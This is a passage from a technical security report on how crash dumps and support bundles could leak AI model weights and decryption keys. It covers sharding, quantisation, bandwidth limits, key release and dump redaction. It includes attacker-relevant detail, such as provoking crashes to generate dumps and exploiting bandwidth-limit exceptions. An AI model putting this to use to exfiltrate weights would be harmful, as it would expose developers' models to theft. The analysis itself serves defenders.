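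More generally, if a model has P parameters of b bytes each and the operator divides it evenly over N GPUs, each GPU holds

P × b / N

bytes of weights. At two bytes per parameter, the same model would take up 2,000 GB and need two such servers. At half a byte, it would take up 500 GB and fit on four GPUs. In all three cases, one GPU holds 125 GB, but its share of the model ranges from a sixteenth to a quarter.

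A smaller model may fit on a single GPU. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 GB, so a dump from one H200 could contain all of it. AI developers run many models of this size, so the difficulty of collecting the pieces mainly protects the largest ones.

For the trillion-parameter model, a full set would be eight dumps, one from each GPU. Operators often run one host process per GPU, in which case a single fault would probably produce a dump with an eighth of the weights. A company with many servers running the same model might collect other eighths over time. If each fault hits one of the eight positions at random, the average number of dumps needed to collect all eight is

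8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 21.7.

The chance that the first eight dumps cover all eight positions is about 0.24%. The pieces would also have to come from the same version of the model and from servers that divide it the same way.

There are quicker ways to get a full set. If one host process controls all eight GPUs, its dump might cover all of them. NVIDIA offers an option to include only the contexts that encountered a fault, which implies that the default can include others. An engineer investigating a hang could also request a dump from every GPU to find which one was holding up the rest.

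One fault could cause others. In programs that use several GPUs, each process often gives the others direct access to its memory. You notes that when one process exits, its memory becomes invalid, and a GPU that tries to read it can report an illegal memory access. If dumps are on, the driver could then write a dump for that GPU too. But the guide lists invalid access to another GPU's memory over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, among the hardware errors that do not trigger a dump. Whether one crash would produce eight dumps therefore depends on how the GPUs share memory and how the driver classifies the error.

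The table shows how long it would take to write or move the weights alone at several speeds chosen for illustration. A real dump would take up to 13% longer because it also contains the rest of the GPU's memory.

| Speed | 125 GB from one GPU | 1,000 GB from all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GB per second, a fast local disk | About 1 minute | About 8 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second, a data-centre network | Under 2 minutes | About 13 minutes |
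| 1 gigabit per second, an office network | About 17 minutes | About 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second, a slower internet link | About 2 hours 47 minutes | About 22 hours |

At these speeds, an engineer could move one GPU's dump to a workstation in about an hour. Compression may not shrink the dump much, because trained weights contain far fewer repeated values than most program data. The main practical obstacle is how long the service stays frozen while the driver writes the file. The forum user with the 60.7 GB dump complained that the process was very slow.

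### What partial weights are worth

The value of one GPU's dump depends on how the operator has divided the model. A large language model is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by large tables of weights. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every table. Multiplying an input x by a table W gives the output y = Wx. If the operator divides the rows of W among eight GPUs, a thief with the first slice can compute only the first eighth of y. The next layer needs all of y, so the thief can't continue the calculation. Nor can the thief work out the missing slices from the one in the dump, because training gave them different values.

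In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds several complete layers. A dump from one GPU could give a thief, for example, the first ten layers of an 80-layer model. These layers would process text correctly but couldn't produce an answer on their own. The thief could train new layers on top of them, which might cost less than training a whole model, but the savings are uncertain because most of the model would still be missing.

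Some models contain many blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each piece of text. An operator can put different experts on different GPUs and copy the shared layers to every GPU. With eight GPUs, a dump from one could contain all the shared layers and an eighth of the experts. A thief might be able to run this reduced model, but it would probably work badly because it would often need a missing expert.

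A partial dump also reveals parts of the model's design. The sizes of the tables show the model's dimensions, and the stored values show how the company compresses its weights. A competitor could find this useful even if the model did not run. If the company made its model by fine-tuning published weights, the thief could fill the gaps from the public version, although the result would have only part of the fine-tuning.

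Even with a complete set of dumps, a thief would still have to work out how the weights were laid out in memory. A dump contains blocks of raw numbers at memory addresses, often without the names that a model file would give them, and some programs rearrange weights in GPU memory to make calculations faster. Recovering the layout would take skilled work but would probably be possible, because the software that runs the model may be publicly available, as vLLM is. The thief could use it to run another model of the same design and see how it arranges the weights.

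### What quantised weights are worth

Companies often quantise a model before running it, which means that they round its weights so that each takes up less memory. In a simple scheme, the program stores a weight w as a small whole number q and gives a group of weights a shared scale s, so that

w ≈ s × q.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.14 and q can range from −7 to 7, which fits in half a byte. The scale is then 0.02. The program stores a weight of 0.053 as 3, because 0.053 / 0.02 is 2.65, and later reads it back as 0.06. No weight in the group changes by more than 0.01. With one byte per weight, q can range from −127 to 127, and the largest error falls to about 0.0006.

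The GPU needs both q and s to run the model, so a full dump contains both. A thief with all eight dumps would have the same rounded model that the company serves to its customers. Quantisation therefore barely reduces the model's value to someone who wants to run it.

The loss is greater for someone who wants to train the model further. Training makes many small changes to the weights, and a change of 0.001 would usually vanish when the program rounds to the nearest 0.02. The thief can avoid this by converting the weights back to a more precise format first. The original rounding errors would remain, but further training might correct some of the damage they caused.

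Quantisation could make theft easier because it reduces the number of GPUs that hold the model and the amount of data a thief has to move. At half a byte per parameter, the thief needs four dumps instead of eight.

### Limits on outbound bandwidth

Because model weights are large, a company can make them harder to steal by limiting how quickly data leaves the systems that hold them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind. Its security systems can block a transfer when unusual traffic suggests that someone may be stealing weights. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to be low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights out undetected.

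The limits were among more than 100 new controls in the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections that Anthropic adopted with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, describes the limits as more experimental than the other controls. Anthropic also introduced a rule that employees who need access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person.

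Neither document gives the maximum speed, but a rough calculation shows how a strict limit would affect debugging. If a company wanted the theft of 1,000 GB to take at least 30 days, it would have to restrict outbound traffic to about 33 GB per day, or 3.1 megabits per second. One GPU's 125 GB of weights would then take 3.75 days to leave. An engineer trying to end an outage could not wait that long and would have to use a smaller dump, examine the full one inside the protected network or ask for an exception.

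Exceptions are the weak point in these controls. A company might allow its crash-reporting service to send large files to the debugging environment, or might apply no limit because it counts the transfer as internal traffic. The dump could then reach a less protected network at full speed, and a thief could copy it from there. An engineer who opens a full GPU core dump also has access to weights, but the approval system may not treat the request as one for weights. In its report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as continuing work. It did not say what the exceptions were, so the statement is not evidence that they included crash dumps.

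The standard is meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but it excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic. A group as capable as Storm-0558 could fall into that category. For models that run on another company's systems, Anthropic requires equivalent controls, including access approval and audit logs. Its examples don't include bandwidth limits, though Anthropic doesn't present the list as complete.

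Anthropic's most recent public description of its plans, the Frontier Safety Roadmap as updated on 19 October 2026, does not mention a bandwidth limit. In it, Anthropic says that it plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections and that they will remain at least as rigorous, although the specific tools may change. Anthropic withholds some details to avoid helping attackers, so the limit may have become stricter, stayed the same or been replaced by another control.

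The same update describes progress towards stronger isolation. In 2025, Anthropic called bandwidth limits a step towards networks with no outside connection, but in May 2026 it doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to test how much they would slow its work, though it had not focused on matching physical security. It planned to deploy systems that run models in isolated environments "in the near future". Isolation would make an unnoticed transfer much harder, but engineers would still need to diagnose faults, either inside the isolated environment or by taking diagnostic files out in an approved way.

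Anthropic also aims to have comprehensive, central records of its critical AI development activities by January 2027. Such records would help in a case like Microsoft's only if they also covered dumps.

### How much protection size gives

Model weights are harder to leak than keys because they are much larger. A 32-byte signing key is too small for any practical bandwidth limit to stop, but a full dump of a large model can fill a disk, freeze a service for minutes and cause a jump in network traffic. Staff would probably notice at least one of these, especially if the files came from several GPUs.

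Ordinary debugging practice also favours small dumps. The guide by You calls full dumps of large models impractical because they can reach hundreds of GiB, and recommends skipping every kind of GPU memory that the flags cover. The remaining file still identifies the faulty function, which is usually what the developer needs. The guide also advises against turning on GPU core dumps in production, because the extra error checks slow the GPU down. It recommends waiting until the developer can reliably reproduce the fault.

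Developers can often reproduce a fault without the real weights. In the vLLM guide's last example, the program failed because it assumed that two of the model's dimensions were equal, but in GLM-4.5V they differ. A model with the same dimensions and random weights would presumably have failed in the same way, and a full dump of it would have contained no weights worth stealing.

The advice is less helpful for faults that appear only under production traffic. An engineer who can't reproduce one elsewhere has a reason to turn on dumps in production, possibly in a hurry during an outage. The simplest way is to set one environment variable, which produces a full dump. Leaving the weights out requires further flags, and the engineer can easily forget them or use a driver version that ignores them.

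A very large model is therefore at risk mainly in unusual circumstances. Somebody has to turn the feature on, the settings have to include global memory, and the driver needs enough time and disk space to finish. A thief then has to collect enough of the dump files and get them out without triggering an alarm. If a model fits on one GPU, the thief needs only one file, and 70 GB is much easier to overlook in a company's ordinary traffic than 1,000 GB.

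These conditions are also related. A company that has approved a route for large GPU core dumps has probably given the files enough storage, allowed them through its bandwidth limits and told its staff to expect the traffic. The size of a full dump would do little to reveal a theft there.

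## Whether host dumps and support files could carry the keys to encrypted weights

A full GPU core dump of a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The data key that decrypts an encrypted weight file is far smaller and may be just as useful to a thief, and it can be in host memory, the server's ordinary memory as opposed to the GPUs' memory. AI developers can store weights encrypted, but a server has to decrypt them to run the model. *Confidential Inference Paper*, on Anthropic's website, notes that methods of computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical at the scale and speed AI models need. Host memory therefore contains the key for at least part of the loading process, and a full dump of the program at that point would normally include it.

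No one is publicly known to have stolen a model's data key from a dump, but it is possible given how servers load weights and what diagnostic files can contain.

### From encrypted file to running model

The usual method is envelope encryption. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, encrypts the data key under a master key, and stores the encrypted data key alongside the weights. The master key stays in a key service, often inside a hardware security module. To load the model, the server identifies itself to the key service and sends it the encrypted data key. The service decrypts, or "unwraps", the data key and returns it. The server then uses the data key to decrypt the weights.

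In a simple system, the server identifies itself with a cloud access token. A stricter method is attestation, in which the server also has to prove what hardware and software it is running. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes attestation for a confidential virtual machine (VM), whose memory the processor keeps encrypted against the operator of the physical machine:

1. The developer gives the model's key to a key service, together with a policy for releasing it.
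2. The company that runs the hardware starts the VM from an image supplied by the developer.
3. A verifier issues a nonce, a random number used only once, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
4. Software in the VM collects evidence about the processor, the GPU and the VM's own software, and ties it to the nonce.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the expected values.
6. The key service confirms the VM's identity and the result of the check, then releases the key into the VM over a secure channel.
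7. The inference program, which runs the model, reads the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

The weights then have to reach the GPUs. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that the processor's protected environment re-encrypts them before the transfer, and that the GPU keeps them in a protected region of its own memory. Even then, the weights are briefly unencrypted in the VM's memory, between decryption and re-encryption. An ordinary server copies them to the GPU unencrypted.

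The table shows what a full process dump of the inference program would probably contain at each stage, assuming the program requests the key and decrypts the weights itself.

| Stage | Data key | Cloud credentials | Decrypted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server starts and finds the encrypted file | No | Yes | No |
| It proves its identity | No | Yes | No |
| The key service returns the data key | Yes | Yes | No |
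| The program decrypts the file | Yes | Yes | The pieces it is working on |
| It copies the weights to the GPUs | Yes, unless the program has erased it | Yes | Those still in its buffers |
| The model answers requests | If the program kept it or failed to erase it | Usually | Leftovers, or everything if the program keeps a copy |

A kernel dump would normally contain none of these secrets, because the program decrypts the weights in its own memory. It could contain a key if the operating system decrypts the file instead, as it does with disk encryption. A whole-machine dump would normally contain the same secrets as a full process dump.

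Programs other than the inference program may also handle the key. In the container version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a separate component called Confidential Data Hub requests the key from the key service. A dump of that component could contain the key even if the inference program had already erased its own copy.

### How long the key and the weights are exposed

Suppose a server decrypts a 1,000 GB weight file at 5 GB per second, so that loading takes 200 seconds. If the server restarts once a week, a crash at a random moment would have about a one in 3,000 chance of happening during loading.

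The real chance is probably higher, because crashes are more likely while a model is loading. During loading, the program allocates most of the memory it will ever use and applies its settings for the first time, so this is when it fails if it runs out of memory or the file doesn't match the settings. An automatic restart may repeat the failure every few minutes and leave a new dump each time.

How long the data key stays in memory matters more than how long loading takes. If the program keeps the key until it exits, perhaps so that it can reload part of the model, every full dump of the program will contain it. Erasing the key after loading helps only if the program erases every copy. Encryption libraries often store an expanded form of the key separately, and many inference programs use Python, whose standard byte strings cannot be overwritten.

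How many decrypted weights a dump contains depends on how the program loads them. If eight processes each decrypt 1 GB at a time, a dump of one process would contain about a thousandth of the model. If the program decrypts the whole file before copying any of it to the GPUs, the dump could contain the whole model. If the program maps a decrypted file into memory instead of reading it into a buffer, a Linux core dump leaves that file out by default.

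### A 32-byte key and a terabyte file

A data key, like a signing key, is too small for a bandwidth limit to stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives the example of a server from which researchers can receive at most 400 KB per hour. At that rate, 1,000 GB of weights would take about 285 years to transfer, and a 32-byte key would take less than a third of a second. RAND found "heated debate" among the experts it interviewed about whether such limits are effective and worthwhile.

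A thief who finds a data key in a debugging environment can't use it without also stealing the matching encrypted file from wherever the company stores it. If that file is on an isolated network with a strict limit on outgoing data, it is as hard to steal as the unencrypted weights would be.

Companies have less reason to isolate a file that is already encrypted. Backups and copies in other regions are safer in encrypted form, so a company may make more of them and guard them less closely. If another company hosts the model, the encrypted file has also left the developer's network by design. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes an arrangement in which the developer ships the encrypted model to the operator of the hardware. An intruder in the operator's storage, or a dishonest employee there, could already have the terabyte-sized file and need only the key, so the developer's own bandwidth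 limits would not prevent the theft.

Attestation controls which machines can get the key from the key service, but it doesn't control use of the key after release. Anyone who copies the key from a later dump can use it on any computer without passing attestation.

Cloud credentials in the same dump could help a thief get the encrypted file. An inference server needs permission to read the weight file, and any token it uses for this is in its memory. If the key service does not require attestation, the same token may also let its holder ask the service to unwrap the data key. A thief could then download the file and get the key even if the key was not in the dump, much as the credentials in Cariad's heap dump gave access to a separate store of customer data. If the key service requires attestation, the token might still give access to the file, but the thief would need the dump to contain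 the data key as well to decrypt it.

The company can also limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. It can make the storage service accept the token only from certain network addresses, and it can allow the server to read only the model it runs. Neither measure limits the use of a stolen data key, because decrypting with the key doesn't require contacting any service.

### What expiry and rotation change

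A short-lived token soon expires, while a permanent access key works until somebody cancels it. If a token has one hour left when the program crashes, and a thief finds the dump at a random time during the 90 days the company keeps it, the chance that the token still works is 1 in 2,160, or about 0.05%. With 12 hours left, the chance is about 0.6%.

These figures apply to a thief who finds an old file. An intruder who already has access to the debugging environment could watch for new dumps and try the tokens in each one as it arrives. If the crash-reporting service uploads a dump within ten minutes, a one-hour token issued just before the crash would still work for at least 50 minutes. That is long enough to steal a key or a small model, though perhaps not a terabyte of data.

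A stolen data key can decrypt any remaining copy of the file that the company encrypted with it, even after the company retires the key. A stolen signing key, by contrast, becomes useless once the company retires it and its services stop accepting signatures made with it, as happened with the Microsoft key that Storm-0558 stole.

Key rotation can therefore mean replacing the master key or replacing the data key. If the company replaces only the master key, it may encrypt the data key again under the new one, but the data key and the weight file remain the same, so a data key from an old dump would still open the current file. To prevent that, the company has to choose a new data key and encrypt the weights again with it.

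Re-encrypting 1,000 GB with a new key at 2 GB per second takes about eight minutes. Finding and deleting every old copy is harder. A backup made before the change contains the same model, and the old key still opens it. The change also doesn't affect a thief who has already copied the encrypted file.

The developer can reduce the damage by encrypting each copy of the model with its own data key. A key from a dump in one data centre would then open only that data centre's copy. Releasing new versions often also helps, since an old key and file give the thief an outdated model. However, a model a few months old might still be very valuable.

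### What support bundles collect

Not every diagnostic file includes the contents of memory. When a GPU fails, an engineer is often asked for a support bundle, a package of files for the vendor. For NVIDIA's GPUs on Linux, the usual tool is the script nvidia-bug-report.sh. According to Debian's *nvidia-bug-report.sh* page, the script needs full administrator rights and collects system information in one compressed log file. The user can email the file to NVIDIA or post it on the company's Linux forum.

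*Using the nvidia bug report.log file to troubleshoot your system*, a guide from the GPU rental company Lambda, shows some of the file's contents, including tables describing the hardware, down to the number of processor cores, and GPU error messages from the system's log. This information would help an attacker understand the server, but it does not include the memory of the inference program. A log can still contain a credential if a program printed one, just as Cloudflare's support cases contained tokens that customers had pasted into the text.

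The script also usually runs a second tool, nvidia-debugdump, whose output is harder to judge. NVIDIA's manual for an older driver describes the output only as "internal GPU state" in a binary file, which engineers need NVIDIA's internal tools to interpret. The file could contain just a few kilobytes of settings, or it could include some of the data the GPU was processing. Customers can't easily check before sending it.

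Email systems commonly reject attachments larger than about 25 MB, so a report that customers send by email can't contain the 125 GB of weights on one GPU, though it could contain keys.

Cloud providers use the same script. Google Cloud's *Generate NVIDIA bug report for Blackwell GPUs*, which covers a recent generation of NVIDIA chips, tells customers to install extra firmware tools on some systems. With these tools installed, the script adds a section labelled "GPU MST dump". Tools of this kind normally read a device's registers, the small storage cells that hold its settings and status, so "dump" here does not imply a copy of the GPU's main memory.

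Another NVIDIA diagnostic tool works through the management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control a server remotely. The tool collects the controller's logs, self-test results and the registers of some supporting chips. These are unlikely to contain a data key or model weights.

| Bundle or tool | Documented contents | Memory that could hold keys or weights |
|---|---|---|
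| nvidia-bug-report.sh | System information, hardware tables and GPU error messages, usually with the output of nvidia-debugdump | None in the log portion; uncertain in the binary portion |
| nvidia-debugdump | Internal GPU state | Not specified |
| NVIDIA's management-controller tool | Logs, self-test results and register dumps | Unlikely |
| Tricerat's support ZIP | Logs and full-memory dumps of crashed programs | Yes |

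An AI company's engineers could put together a bundle like the one for Tricerat's printing software. If the standard report doesn't explain a fault, the vendor may also ask for a core dump. The engineer would then add a file of memory contents to a ticket that had contained only logs.

### Who holds the files when a partner hosts the model

A developer may run its model on another company's hardware. In an ordinary cloud service, the developer controls the VM and the provider controls the physical machine it runs on. Either can create files containing the VM's memory. The table shows the usual division of control, inferred from how virtual machines work, though individual contracts and services may differ.

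| File | Who can create it | Where it goes first | Who has the access records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dump of a program in the VM | The VM's operating system after a crash, or the developer's engineers | The VM's disk or the developer's cloud storage | The developer, if it has set up auditing |
| Kernel or whole-machine dump of the VM | The same; the provider may also be able to force a crash | The VM's disk or the developer's cloud storage | The developer, if it has set up auditing |
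| Copy of the VM's memory made from outside | The provider's administrators | The provider's systems | The provider |
| Dump of the physical machine | The machine's operating system after a crash, or the provider's administrators | The provider's systems | The provider |
| Snapshot of the VM's disk | The developer, through its cloud account, or the provider's administrators | The provider's storage | The developer for its own account; the provider for its staff |

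A disk snapshot includes any dump that the VM had already written to its disk. If an engineer later deletes the dump, the copy in the snapshot remains, and a clean-up job inside the VM can't reach it. The snapshot does not normally include the VM's memory, although some virtualisation software can save both.

Copies made from outside the VM would include host memory but normally not the memory of GPUs assigned to the VM, because that is on separate chips. The data key and credentials would therefore be more exposed than the weights. With a confidential VM, the memory in the provider's copy would be encrypted. But the VM's own operating system can read that memory, so a dump the VM makes of itself would be unencrypted unless the developer had arranged to encrypt the file.

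NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns monitoring and incident response to the company that runs the hardware, but denies it access to unencrypted weights, model keys and decrypted memory. NVIDIA says support staff should not be able to see these things "through normal platform control" either. The design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator, faulty inference software or an application that logs its users' data. An inference program that leaves its data key in a dump would be a similar case, because the leak would start inside the protected VM.

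At least one developer, Cohere, sells a service of this kind. According to the company's *Confidential Computing Primer*, Model Vault Encrypted runs models in a confidential VM and uses an attestation service from Intel. Investigating a suspected theft might therefore require records from the model developer, the cloud provider and the attestation service, since each would have only part of the history.

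An ordinary VM is protected from the provider's staff mainly by rules about who may access it. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google Cloud's Access Approval, for example, let customers approve or refuse certain requests by the provider's staff to access their data. These systems help when an engineer asks to open a customer's VM. They may not help when a physical machine crashes and automatically saves a dump, because nobody has asked to see any customer's data. Whether opening the dump later requires approval depends on whether the provider classifies the file as customer data or as its own diagnostic data.

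From inside an ordinary VM, the developer could see that the machine had restarted, but not whether the provider had saved a dump, how long it kept the file, which engineers opened it or whether the provider passed it to a hardware vendor for analysis. The developer would have to rely on the provider's records for that information. Anthropic requires audit logs from companies that host its models, but logs made inside the VM would not record a dump made outside it.

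NVIDIA's bug-report script is easier for the developer to control. When the GPU's driver runs inside the VM, someone with administrator rights there has to run the script, and that is normally one of the developer's engineers. The engineer can read the log before sending it, except for the binary part. The provider, however, can run the management-controller tool without entering the VM.

### What weight-security reports say about dumps

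RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, but crash dumps and support bundles are not among them. The report cites Storm-0558 as an example of an attack through a company's suppliers and says that the group obtained a signing key, but not how. Its source for this is a news article from July 2023, two months before Microsoft first proposed the crash dump explanation.

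Several of RAND's broader categories would still cover dumps. One is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", including files left over from training and temporary copies that a researcher forgot to delete. A GPU core dump with weights in it is such a copy. Another is exposed credentials, which would cover a token in a host dump. RAND also recognises that a thief may go after the key instead of the weights. It considers the weights too large to leak through side channels, such as a chip's power use or radio emissions, but warns that an attacker could obtain a decryption key that way. It also gives examples of attackers extracting passwords and encryption keys from memory, either with malware or by freezing the memory chips.

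The report proposes five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most capable states. Some of its rules would prohibit unsafe dumps if a company applied them literally. At SL2, nobody may copy weights to "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system", which would rule out a full GPU core dump. Keys must be in a key management system and never stored in plain form, so a host dump that contains the data key breaks this rule. At SL4, total output from the protected systems may not exceed about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 1,000 GB model, that is about 50 GB, so sending out one GPU's 125 GB of weights would use two and a half years' allowance.

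A company could follow these rules as its staff understood them and still overlook dumps. SL2 calls for companies to prevent unauthorised copies of the weights or regularly search their networks for them. A search for known model files would probably miss weights inside a dump, because the dump has a different name and format. The security team might also assume that keys are stored only in the key management system, and not consider the debugging environment.

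RAND comes closest to this problem in its discussion of debugging. It notes that popular debugging software gives users full access to the weights and so fails the SL3 rules, which require interfaces that are hard to use for copying. It also warns that an attacker might deliberately disrupt a critical service so that staff rushing to repair it connect debugging equipment to an isolated network. At SL5, staff may not do this even if the system is down. An attacker who can make a server crash repeatedly could use the same tactic with dumps, creating both the files and the pressure to send them somewhere for analysis.

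*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) extends this framework with the first revision of a standard for data centres that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the framework to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems and identifies 44 ways to steal them. This knowledge is spread across source code, documents and experimental systems, and dumps can also reveal parts of a model's design. Encrypting the weight file would not prevent that leak, because the running program needs the design information unencrypted.

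## Controls that keep secrets out of dumps, and how they fail

Reports on weight security rarely mention crash dumps, but researchers have worked on protecting dumps since at least 2003. A company can protect a secret before it enters memory, while the system writes the dump, or after the file exists. The later the company acts, the more copies of the secret it may have to find. Most of these controls also make faults harder to diagnose.

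### Keeping the key out of memory

A dump can't contain a key that was never in the memory it copies. A login service that keeps its signing key in a hardware security module (HSM) sends each token to the module and gets back a signature, so a dump of the service could contain the tokens and signatures but not the key.

The dump could still contain the credential the service uses to log in to the HSM. A thief who had this credential and could reach the HSM over the network might get it to sign forged tokens. But the thief couldn't copy the key out of the HSM, the HSM could record each request, and the company could cut off access by revoking the credential.

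Since the Storm-0558 theft, Microsoft has changed its consumer and business identity systems, which now use its managed HSM service to generate, store and automatically replace their token signing keys. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* covers this first stage of the change, which Microsoft announced in September 2024. Automatic replacement also addresses the manual procedure that had left the 2016 key in use.

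Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) adds that the new storage relies on virtualization-based security, a Windows feature that reserves memory the ordinary operating system can't read. By then, Microsoft had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines (VMs) and was moving the business one. According to Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*, which summarises progress up to a November 2025 report, about 95% of the VMs that sign business tokens had moved.

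The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) quotes Charlie Bell, Microsoft's security chief, as saying the improvements help against the attack routes that "we suspect" Storm-0558 used, so Microsoft evidently still had no proof of the route. An HSM is still a sensible response to most of the explanations for the theft, because it also keeps the key out of ordinary backups and test files. The confidential VMs add protection for the signing service's other data if the physical machine crashes, but not if the VM saves a dump of itself. All the information about these changes comes from Microsoft.

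The main drawback of an HSM is that it slows signing, because every signature requires a request to the device. Microsoft had to build a high-throughput version of its HSM service for one of its own licensing systems. It has also developed the Azure Integrated HSM, a key-protection chip inside its servers, which should reduce the delay. Using an HSM barely hinders debugging, since an engineer rarely needs to see the value of a key.

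HSMs are less useful for model weights. At a hypothetical 100 MB per second, an HSM would take almost three hours to decrypt a 1,000 GB weight file. In practice, the server decrypts the weights itself, so both the data key and the weights still enter its memory.

### Leaving secrets out of the dump

If a program has to hold a key in memory, it can ask the system to leave that memory out of any dump. On Linux, it can mark a range of memory pages as not to be dumped. On Windows, it can call a function to register a block of memory to be left out of error reports.

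Some encryption libraries have allocators that do this automatically. OpenSSL has a "secure heap" that Linux leaves out of core dumps and does not write to disk when memory runs short. Libsodium also surrounds each protected block with pages that the program cannot access, so a faulty function that reads past the end of a neighbouring buffer crashes the program instead of returning the key.

These allocators protect only the copy of the key that they hold. If the program first reads the key from a file into an ordinary buffer, or copies it to the stack during a calculation, a dump can contain those copies. If the application doesn't set up OpenSSL's secure heap, the library uses ordinary memory without reporting an error.

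The Linux mark applies only to dumps of a single process, so a whole-machine dump may still include the marked pages. GDB, the standard Linux debugger, normally leaves out the marked pages when an engineer saves a dump of a running program, but it has a setting to include them.

Makers of small devices use similar methods. *Coredumps and Sensitive Data*, a guide from Memfault, which collects crash data from such devices, describes two. A programmer can put sensitive variables in a separate section of memory and omit that section from dumps, or write a function that erases the variables after the crash, before the device saves anything. Memfault says the second method can be easier. It also recommends keeping sensitive data in fixed buffers, not on the stack, to avoid unexpected copies. A fixed buffer is also easy to find after a crash, when damaged pointers could send the erasing function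 to the wrong place.

A more drastic option is to turn dumps off. SEI recommends that programs that handle secrets set the maximum core dump size to zero. One reader of its guidance, Joseph C. Sible, argued that this is excessive because it makes every crash harder to debug, and suggested excluding only the sensitive data. For GPU faults, NVIDIA offers a compromise, a flag that logs the error details without creating a dump file.

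Setting the core dump size limit to zero can also fail to prevent a dump. According to the Linux manual, the kernel does not enforce the limit when it passes a dump to a helper program instead of writing the file itself. Many current Linux systems use a helper, so the limit works only if the helper applies it. A program can avoid this by marking itself "not dumpable", which prevents the kernel from dumping it and stops unprivileged programs from attaching a debugger to it. An engineer who needs a dump during an outage may remove this protection by changing the program or its settings, and might forget to restore it.

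### When the capture tool is the leak

The helper programs that save dumps can themselves expose secrets. In May 2025, the security company Qualys disclosed race conditions in Apport, the helper on Ubuntu, and systemd-coredump, the helper on many other Linux systems. An attacker with an ordinary account on the machine could use either flaw to read the dump of a program that ran with higher privileges. In a demonstration, Qualys obtained password hashes, which are scrambled forms of users' passwords that an attacker can try to crack by guessing.

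The fault was in how the helper decided who owned the dump. Users may read dumps of their own programs but not those of privileged programs, so the helper must determine whose program crashed. It runs a moment after the crash, and an attacker who changed the situation in between could make the helper give the dump to the wrong user.

The developers of both tools released fixes. For administrators who could not install them yet, Qualys suggested turning off dumps for privileged programs, which meant that nobody could use a dump to diagnose those programs' crashes. The attack required an account on the machine, so outsiders could not exploit it as they could the open heap-dump addresses at Cariad and TeleMessage. But it could have helped an intruder with limited access to gain more.

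This also affects the other controls, because many of them run at the same point. A helper that also redacts, encrypts or uploads the dump needs more code, and that code handles secrets with administrator rights. Some of it will rarely run except during a crash, so testing can easily miss its faults.

### Redacting the dump

Redaction allows the system to save a dump but removes sensitive data from it. The difficulty is deciding which data is sensitive.

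Programmers can decide in the source code which data to keep out of a dump. *Scrash* (Broadwell, Harren and Sastry, 2003) describes a tool for doing this in C programs. The programmer marks a variable as sensitive, and the tool analyses the program to find every other variable that its contents might reach. It then rewrites the program to keep these variables in a separate region of memory. After a crash, a cleaning program finds that region in the core dump and overwrites it.

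The researchers tested this by crashing the OpenSSH client while the password "abracadabra" was in memory. The password was readable in a dump of the original program, but cleaning removed it from a dump of the rewritten one. A copying program that relies on the SSH client took 21.7 seconds to transfer a 100 MB file, about 6% longer than the 20.5 seconds it took before the rewrite.

Cleaning made the dumps considerably less useful for debugging. About 98% of the client's requests for heap memory went to the region that the cleaner erases, because nearly everything an SSH client handles comes from the user or the network. Broadwell and colleagues argued that the connection's control structures, which remained in the dump, were more useful to a developer than the data in transit. That is probably true for many faults, but not for those caused by unusual data.

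Scrash cannot rewrite libraries that are available only as binaries. A function in such a library that copies text might, for example, leave a character of the password on the ordinary stack. This would be a serious weakness in a signing service if its encryption library came in binary form, because that library handles the key more than any other code does. The researchers suggested rebuilding the libraries with Scrash but had not done so.

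Castro and colleagues tried to avoid sending memory at all. Their system records a program's input while the program runs. After a crash, it replays the input and notes every condition that led the program to the failure, such as "the first letter is G" or "the address is longer than 20 characters". A constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy a list of conditions, then creates a new input that meets these conditions but is otherwise unrelated to the original. The developer receives the new input and can use it to reproduce the crash.

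The system also estimates how much the report reveals. If a fraction α of all possible inputs of the same length meet the conditions, the report reveals

−log₂ α

bits about the original. If one input in 1,024 meets them, for instance, the report reveals 10 bits. A user could look at this figure before deciding whether to send the report.

The researchers tested five programs. In one test, a confidential 2.48 MB document crashed Microsoft Word, and the replacement document revealed at most 0.19% of the original's bits. A text-recovery tool found 28,295 words in the original and three in the replacement, all related to formatting. The reports for two web servers revealed 5% and 12.2% of the input bits, but the researchers found that these were standard parts of the requests, not users' data. The Word report took 90 seconds to create and the others took 10 seconds or less.

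This method is least reliable for race conditions and other faults that depend on an unlikely order of operations in different threads, which are also the faults for which developers most need a dump. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that a replay may not reproduce them. The system also has to keep a log of the original input, which is as sensitive as the data removed from the report. If very few inputs lead to the fault by the same path, even the new input can reveal private details. *REAP*, a later system, tries to reduce this risk by looking for a different path to the same failure.

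Another approach is to keep only the data that developers normally need. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Desensitization*, reasoned that programs contain many kinds of private data but developers use only a few methods to analyse crashes. Their tool keeps pointers, heap metadata and possible traces of an attack, and zeroes everything else. It needs no source code and can also process existing dumps.

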